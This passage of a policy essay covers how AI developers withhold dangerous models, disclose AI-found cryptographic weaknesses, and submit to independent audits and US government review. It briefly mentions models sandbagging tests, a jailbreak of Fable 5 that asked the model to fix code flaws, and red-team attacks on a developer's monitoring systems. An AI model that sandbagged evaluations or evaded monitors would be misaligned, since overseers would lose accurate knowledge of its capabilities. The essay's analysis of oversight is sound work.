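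Outsiders could check at least some of these results without Mythos. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone with the code can run it and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed and is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but human experts still have to check that the theorem matches the claim.

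The blog post *Cartel or Not?* accuses Anthropic of breaking the norms of security research with Mythos, because the company withheld the capability, evaluated its own evidence and controlled the disclosure process. It contrasts Mythos with a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which AI systems found 54 flaws in four hours, with public rules and results. The contrast is reasonable with respect to evidence. But ordinary coordinated disclosure doesn't require researchers to share the tools they used to find a flaw, so Anthropic didn't violate it by withholding Mythos. Because the rules for disclosing flaws don't cover those tools, following them also doesn't show that a developer has handled its model responsibly.

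### Time to adapt, and disclosing part of a model

One reply to EFF is that people may need time to prepare even when no patch is coming. Websites can work on detectors, schools and newspapers can change their habits, and legislatures can pass laws. EFF also wanted society to take such steps, but it didn't think secrecy would help.

How much a delay helps depends on what people can do with it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was replacing the whole lock system, which many owners would be slow to pay for. A month's warning would have achieved little, and a delay long enough for everyone to change their locks would have been hard to tell from permanent secrecy. A developer who appeals to the need for time should therefore be able to say who will use it and for what. The appeal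 also works only if the developer publishes something, because people cannot prepare for a danger nobody has described.

OpenAI did publish its paper, a small model and some samples, which its defenders can reasonably call partial disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe describe several things that researchers can release separately: general insights, detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools. A developer can withhold the last two and still tell the public a good deal.

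A correction to Zhang's essay shows that partial disclosure can be enough for a critic without the model to find out that a criticism is mistaken. Zhang had accused OpenAI of showing off hand-picked stories and thought the model's unselected output was worse. Alec Radford of OpenAI then pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang added a note accepting that the unselected samples OpenAI had published were much closer in quality to the chosen ones than Zhang had thought.

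But the ability to rebuild a model from a technical paper depends on skill and resources, not good intentions. A well-funded propaganda office could rebuild GPT-2 from the description, whereas a small website that wanted to test its spam filter probably could not. Shevlane and Dafoe argue more generally that leaving out code and tools hinders less capable defenders as well as less capable attackers.

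The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study it, released the model in stages. The team published the code, gave the larger versions to researchers who asked by email, and made those versions public several months later. This is closer to what EFF had in mind, since academics could test the model during the delay and the delay ended. Schneier and Lie want something similar from Anthropic. They ask for far more data about Mythos's performance and for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, though they do not insist on wide access.

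### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

EFF assumed there was no vendor and no patch, and that secrecy would not help. A group of discoveries in late 2026 tests its argument under different conditions. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that would take too long to solve in practice. Organisations are gradually moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different problems that are meant to be hard even for future quantum computers.

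On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected systems, and they are not publishing their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses.

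Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American government systems, had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the change. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's announcement, which said the companies had approached the government to "responsibly disclose recent discoveries". So the phrase now covers a private report to a government, with no promise that the details will ever become public.

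A piece of mathematics has no vendor to fix it, so everyone who uses the weak systems has to replace them, and the government can only urge them to do so. The NSA is also an unusual recipient for such a report, because it breaks codes and may have uses for a weakness that a software vendor would not.

A fix exists, but it takes much longer than a software update. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected moving their own systems to take several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, and no upgrade will protect data they have already copied. This is a strong reason to warn people early, even without technical details.

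EFF's claim that no period of secrecy could reduce the risk looks wrong here. If the methods stay secret while organisations change their systems, attackers have less time to use them. But some organisations will always be late, so secrecy that lasts until everyone has finished could go on forever. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic's cryptography statement says, and doesn't* (2026) points out that the only commitment that includes a year concerns the two companies' own migration. They set no date for publishing their methods and no level of progress at which they would publish them. EFF found much the same gap in OpenAI's announcement in 2019.

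The secrecy also caused confusion. Derek Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) describes online rumours that widely used encryption was already broken and that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of cryptography, was affected. The Financial Times had reported that the flaws did not affect RSA. Readers could not tell which was right, and they still have to take the companies' and governments' word that there is no immediate threat.

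Anthropic had just handled another discovery more openly. On 16 November it showed several outside cryptographers an attack on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the post-quantum standards, and it published the work on 30 November. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group explained in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best earlier attacks. Disclosure was easy because the attack was nowhere near practical. The group has 21 members and advises on how to disclose a break, so it could become for cryptography what CERT/CC is for software.

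None of this amounts to disclosing the models. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. But they have not said which unreleased models found the weaknesses, or what would have to happen before the public could use those models.

The government may also have wanted to stop some of the research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that, according to the New York Times, the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei (2026) also reports a request for a pause in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed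 these reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing such research but not to keeping dangerous results private for a time (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She calls responsible disclosure essential, especially when people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems. Slowing research is different, she argues, because adversaries may make the same discoveries anyway. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but the distinction does not depend on it. A company that keeps a result private can still give defenders a warning they can act on, which is impossible if nobody does the research.

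Goldwasser's argument also assumes that defenders eventually learn enough to act. When the review group assessed the lattice results, it asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they put into each. This is easy to do for the lattice results but harder for the secret weaknesses, because a list of the systems that resisted attack would hint at the ones that did not. Anthropic and OpenAI could avoid this problem by showing the work to independent cryptographers in confidence, as Anthropic did with the lattice results, but they have not said whether they have done so.

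## The case for independent expert assessors

Companies in other industries regularly show their secrets to outsiders who publish only a conclusion. A financial auditor, for instance, reads a company's private records and tells investors whether they can rely on its public accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for developers of frontier AI models, and Schneier and Lie also want outside auditing.

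Brundage and colleagues define an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and evaluating its systems and practices against the law, good industry practice and its own policies. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a researcher who tests a public chatbot is not conducting an audit. This access matters even more when a developer withholds a model, because the public has no version to test.

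The auditors would mostly be private organisations under public supervision, because the authors doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep pace with the technology. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that already assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would probably get more work if developers adopted the idea.

### Why publishing documents is not enough

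Brundage and colleagues think developers should publish more than they do, but doubt that publication alone would let outsiders judge a frontier model. Some facts would help criminals or competitors if published. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make biological weapons, for example. Other facts mean little without an expert to interpret them. A developer writing about its own model also has a reason to leave out bad results, and readers cannot tell whether it has done so.

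Public information will probably become less useful over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, where nobody outside can test them. More capable models may also deliberately do badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and an auditor may need to examine a model's inner workings to detect it.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how much evidence readers can miss. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the part about AI automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public, including internal tests and a staff survey whose results it only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.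 It thought the survey was little help in estimating the overall level of risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people answer such questions unreliably.

### Auditing the whole company

An accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about its developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and consider it a constant danger because developers run many systems and change them often. The public version of a model may have strict filters while staff use one with broader permissions. A model that was safe in testing may become riskier when the developer connects it to a new tool. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help with it when a program splits the job into harmless-looking steps.

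Poor security is the most serious mistake a developer can make with a withheld model. A developer may guard its public service well but leave the computers that store its models exposed. If thieves copy a model from those computers, they can run it without the developer's filters, and withholding it from the public will have achieved very little.

Auditors should therefore examine a developer's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Hardware usage records can reveal a training run that the company never announced. Knowing who wrote a safety report and what incentives they had helps an auditor decide how much to trust it.

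### The four AI Assurance Levels

Examining a whole company takes far longer than testing one model, and people who read an audit need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. A level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, whatever they are, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

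| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says, including that it has hidden nothing | Possible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; computing and decision records; interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
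| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult, perhaps possible in early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; unannounced inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat, and that well-studied cryptography holds | Infeasible, perhaps possible in late 2027 |

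The paper makes both 2027 dates conditional on large investments starting soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but will probably miss fraud. An AAL-1 auditor would notice an obvious dangerous capability or a glaring gap between a company's policy and its documents. An AAL-2 auditor could also find careless safety work or test results the company had chosen because they looked good. Detecting most concealment requires AAL-3, where the auditor has to be sure that the company has left out nothing important. That is hard to establish when someone can carry a model out of a building on a memory stick. The idea for AAL-4 comes partly from arms control, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can. The paper suggests that the United States and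 China might need audits of this kind to check an agreement on AI safety.

They estimate, with much uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could each cost several million dollars a year.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can break into widely used software without expert help. It says its filters cannot reliably prevent this, so it will give the model only to twenty security companies. An auditor could check whether the model has this skill, whether the filters fail, whether danger was the reason for the decision, and whether only the twenty companies and the developer's own staff can use the model.

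An AAL-1 auditor might have three weeks and access through a programming interface. The auditor could give the model programs that the developer had not chosen and run the resulting attacks in a sealed test environment. If the attacks worked, they would confirm the main claim, at least for those programs. The auditor could then switch the filters on and try to get past them.

If the attacks failed, the auditor would learn much less. The model might have the skill but need cleverer instructions than the auditor had time to devise, and AAL-1 cannot rule that out. A short audit is better at confirming that a model is dangerous than at confirming that it is safe, so even AAL-1 is useful when a developer says it is withholding a model because it is dangerous. But the auditor would still have to take the developer's word for how it made that decision and who else had access.

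An AAL-2 auditor would have months to investigate. They could repeat a sample of the developer's tests and read the logs to find out whether the company had published only its most alarming results. They could also read the records of the release decision and interview staff from the safety, security and product teams. Suppose these records showed that the company lacked the computing power to offer the model to the public, and that managers had discussed this before anyone raised a safety concern. The auditor could check this against the company's computing records and report that the danger was real but was not the only reason for withholding the model.

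The auditor could also use statistical tests to check that the security companies were using the model it had examined. But if the developer had secretly given a twenty-first customer access through a separate system, an AAL-2 auditor would probably miss it.

Neither auditor could settle whether the developer was right to withhold the model. That depends partly on whether attackers already have a substitute and how quickly software makers are fixing flaws, and the developer's files contain only part of this information. It also depends on how much risk the public should accept. Brundage and colleagues point out that current regulations contain few substantive safety standards, so an auditor may have little to apply beyond the developer's own policy. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' policies are vague about how much risk is acceptable.

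### Independence and payment

A developer could also hire an auditor who would agree with it. Financial auditing has long had this problem. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients.

They want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they assess. The person leading an audit should not directly own shares in the company, but other team members could if they disclosed them, because many of the best-qualified people hold shares in AI companies and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Audit firms should also avoid selling consulting services to the companies they audit or depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but this would probably be too strict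 for AI because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

People should have to observe a cooling-off period before moving between a developer and an audit firm, in either direction. Otherwise an auditor might go easy on a future employer, or a former employee might judge their own work. A long wait could again exclude too many experts, so the proposal would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

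Standard contracts are meant to stop developers from shopping for a lenient assessor. Developers and assessors now usually negotiate each contract separately and in confidence, so a developer can pick the assessor who asks for the least access or gives the developer the most control over publication. If every contract guaranteed the same minimum access and right to report, assessors could not win work by giving these up.

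Payment is harder to fix, because even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on its findings may want the company's business next year. The paper lists other possible sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, customers in high-risk industries and a levy on AI developers. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well any of these would work, and the paper recommends further research, with progress by the end of 2026. It requires payment from somebody other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above.

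An auditor that a company doesn't pay can still depend on it for access. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, under an unpaid agreement before the model's launch in September, but it needed Anthropic's permission to see anything. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run its own tests. It wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version.

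### METR's assessments of Anthropic

In August, METR began a longer study of Anthropic with much more access. It had started reviewing the company's safety claims in 2025, and Brundage and colleagues count its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports on whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. That question is different from whether to release a model, but the answer also depended on evidence that only the developer had.

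The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw test results for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and brought six METR employees into its offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools.

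METR's assessment resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length and its use of internal records. But AAL-2 also involves testing systems directly and looking at a company's practices more broadly, so METR's work falls somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed, and METR said that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised it. Part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to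 1.4.

METR also had to work out what was causing the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident Anthropic had not simply been increasing its computing power faster. METR roughly guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave their answers little weight. An employee who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the company may learn nothing from the experiment.

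The second report compared these findings with Anthropic's public Risk Report from August, in which the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because Anthropic's safety framework treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a threshold. According to Brinsa, the private version of the Risk Report gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

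METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but it hid how close the company thought it was to the threshold, and nobody could have discovered this without seeing the private report.

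Readers still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information it removed was confidential and could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

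METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than a report that hides its gaps, because readers know where they are relying on trust. But METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for a second auditor with the same access to repeat it, which would test METR's interpretation without publishing Anthropic's secrets.

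### Delay, scarce staff, leaks and capture

METR published its conclusion about the mid-July models almost four months later. A developer might reasonably object that it cannot wait that long before every release, and that it may have a newer model by the time an audit is finished. Brundage and colleagues answer that auditors should check different things at different speeds. Auditors could examine a company's safety culture and decision-making once or twice a year, review a training run or release when it happens, and use software to watch for daily changes. An auditor who already knew the company would not have to start again with each model. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that readers know when it is out of date.

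The objection is weaker when a developer has already decided to withhold a model, because an auditor can work during the delay. Selected defenders could start using the model before the audit is finished. The audit might come too late to influence the choice of defenders, but it could still inform any decision to widen access.

Finding enough auditors may be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in frontier AI safety assessment employed only a few hundred people full-time. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues think these organisations and others could probably provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels, but not at the highest level for every frontier developer. They suggest that accounting and security firms work alongside AI specialists, that academic researchers train as part-time auditors, and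 that formal accreditation maintain standards.

Some money is available for independent assessment. METR's *Updates* report that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But training assessors takes longer than raising money, and METR used two and a half people for eleven weeks to study one question at one company. The shortage of assessors is a good reason to start with the developers and models that pose the greatest danger.

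Every additional outsider who sees a developer's secrets could leak them or have them stolen. In August, METR (2026) described two attacks on it from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. Later, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

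Brundage and colleagues would have auditors work at the company's offices or on its monitored devices, and would divide sensitive information among team members. Some tests could run inside secure hardware that hides the developer's model from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only with small models. Keeping auditors out would not make a developer's secrets safe. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

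The most serious objection is that auditors may become too close to the industry to criticise it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and not independent enough for the job, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

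METR's published work suggests that it is not a captured auditor. It publicly criticised two of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. But Anthropic invited all this scrutiny, and METR's record does not show what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that threatened an important launch. Anthropic could respond by ending METR's access.

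Anthropic has accepted part of the argument for independence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says evaluators should not hold shares in the developer they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Using several assessors would make it harder to silence criticism by dropping one, but Anthropic still chooses them.

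Brundage and colleagues would put auditors under an oversight body modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. The body would set standards, inspect audits and take away the accreditation of auditors who did poor work. To limit capture, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint or remove members. This would address lax auditors more directly than developers that refuse to be audited. To deal with refusals, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI for sensitive uses only from audited companies, or make audits compulsory for the most advanced developers. Until then, they would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, which has little effect on a developer that sells nothing to the public.

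## The case for government assessment before release

A government can compel a developer that no customer, investor or insurer can pressure, and in a democracy it has to answer to voters for how it uses that power. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay published on the law and policy website Just Security in April 2026, made the democratic case for public control soon after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. The essay said Anthropic's choices looked reasonable, but objected that the public had to depend on them. No regulator could have required Anthropic to withhold the model, and no government could have stopped the company from selling it to everyone. The next developer to build such a model might release it at once or publish the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with a model in January 2025.

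A Just Security essay proposes a regulator that could test a model before its public release and pause that release if the risk is unacceptable. The law would define unacceptable risk in advance. The essay supports the threshold in California's SB 53, which is 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but objects that California only requires companies to report on their precautions. It compares the proposed power to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Developers could still train and test models as they liked, because the regulator would step in only when they wanted to release one widely.

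Because of that last feature, the power would stop a developer from releasing a model too early, but would not affect one that withheld a model for a bad reason, gave it to the wrong partners, or never released it. The democratic argument seems to apply to those decisions too, since they determine whether a hospital or a power company gets protection before attackers get a comparable tool.

The argument also assumes that voters can find out what their government decided and why. If they can't, they are trusting an agency much as they previously trusted a company.

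### How Executive Order 14409 works

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up the closest thing the United States has to a national system for assessing models before release.

The agencies first had to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and choose a threshold. A model that scores above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

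The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, permit or clearance for releasing a model.

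Suppose a developer plans to give a new hacking model to twenty security firms on 1 April. It tells the government in February, and the NSA director designates the model. Government testers get access on 2 March and have until the end of the month, while officials and the company agree on which twenty firms will get the model. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and ask for a delay, but the order does not let them require one.

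The order also does not specify when the public should get the model. The 30 days it allows for government review run up to the release to trusted partners, although some news reports describe them as a review before public release. A developer could therefore keep a model among its partners for years and still comply fully.

The tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model would not qualify on the ground that it could help someone make a biological weapon or that it deceived its users. The order does not cover OpenAI's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra in September, for example.

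The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the agencies may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal computer systems also gives attackers another target. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the review, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

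### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different and much stronger power when it sent Anthropic an export control directive. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. The model had the same underlying capabilities as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected users could get, but with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company said it could comply only by switching the models off for all its customers.

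The government did not publish the Anthropic directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department send a company a private letter "informing" it that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but they usually concern particular buyers. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

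Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had been told about the method only verbally, and said it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

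Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to call the problem minor. But the government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the recall. By Anthropic's account, the government also fell short of software disclosure norms, because it gave the company neither full details of the flaw nor time to repair it before the company had to withdraw the product.

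The standoff lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on the release of future models, according to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post that quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

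Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But the company had said in June that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to some jailbreaks and that it did not think perfect resistance was currently possible, so Fable 5 was presumably still open to unreported techniques. The government therefore cannot have required a model to resist every jailbreak, and it has not explained what it did require.

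Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the recall to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The government's testing centre seems to have examined the model a few days before the recall, but its results apparently made little difference. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

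Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security reports the suspicion without endorsing it, and points out that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining publicly what threat it had identified and what would remove it.

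In the same statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security's April essay had argued for something similar. The June recall showed that the government could stop a release even without such a process. This weakens one premise of the April essay but strengthens its case for a law.

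### Who chooses the partners

The government acted earlier with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to initially release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

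OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". The model launched publicly on 9 July. This delay was far less disruptive than the Fable recall because nobody was using the model yet. The delay also had a rough end date, since Altman had hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later".

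In July the government launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June order had called for to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle would also give the White House approval over who could use new models, including the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak. The order does not mention such a role for the clearinghouse, and only provides for developers and the government to select partners together. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* concludes that the government has gained control over the distribution of models without legislation.

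The White House denied this, and an official said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026). That may be true legally, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both just seen the government take a product off the market, so they had good reason to agree to a request that the government called voluntary.

There is a reasonable argument for giving officials some say in choosing partners. A developer is likely to think first of its large customers, and Quartz notes that big companies were among the most common beneficiaries when the developers chose. The June order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations have weak defences and little to offer a developer commercially. But the government's first list for Mythos 5 contained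 only American organisations, although people worldwide run the same software. A national government has no strong reason to prioritise foreign defenders.

Sacks raised a different objection after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, arguing that other countries would not follow American rules. One benchmark is weak evidence that Kimi K3 was as dangerous as the American models. But a purely national review can delay only models from companies under that country's jurisdiction, and it becomes less useful as foreign alternatives improve.

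### A framework that the public cannot read

The White House said it had finished the voluntary AI framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August, officials went through a draft in Washington with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

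In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy around the framework "baffling". McGuire argued that the rules for such an important technology should be neither secret nor voluntary. Forlini could not establish whether officials wanted secrecy for national security reasons, to avoid outside experts' comments, or for another reason.

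The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which capabilities worried the NSA most. But officials could publish the procedure without the tests. Developers and the public would then know who may request a review, how long it takes, what happens when a model crosses the threshold and how a company can dispute the result.

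Secrecy also helps companies that already have good contacts in Washington. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Small developers cannot prepare for rules they haven't read. Leaving out open-source developers also matters for safety. They cannot take back open weights after publishing them, so a review before release would be more useful for their models than for closed ones.

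### The British and American testing institutes

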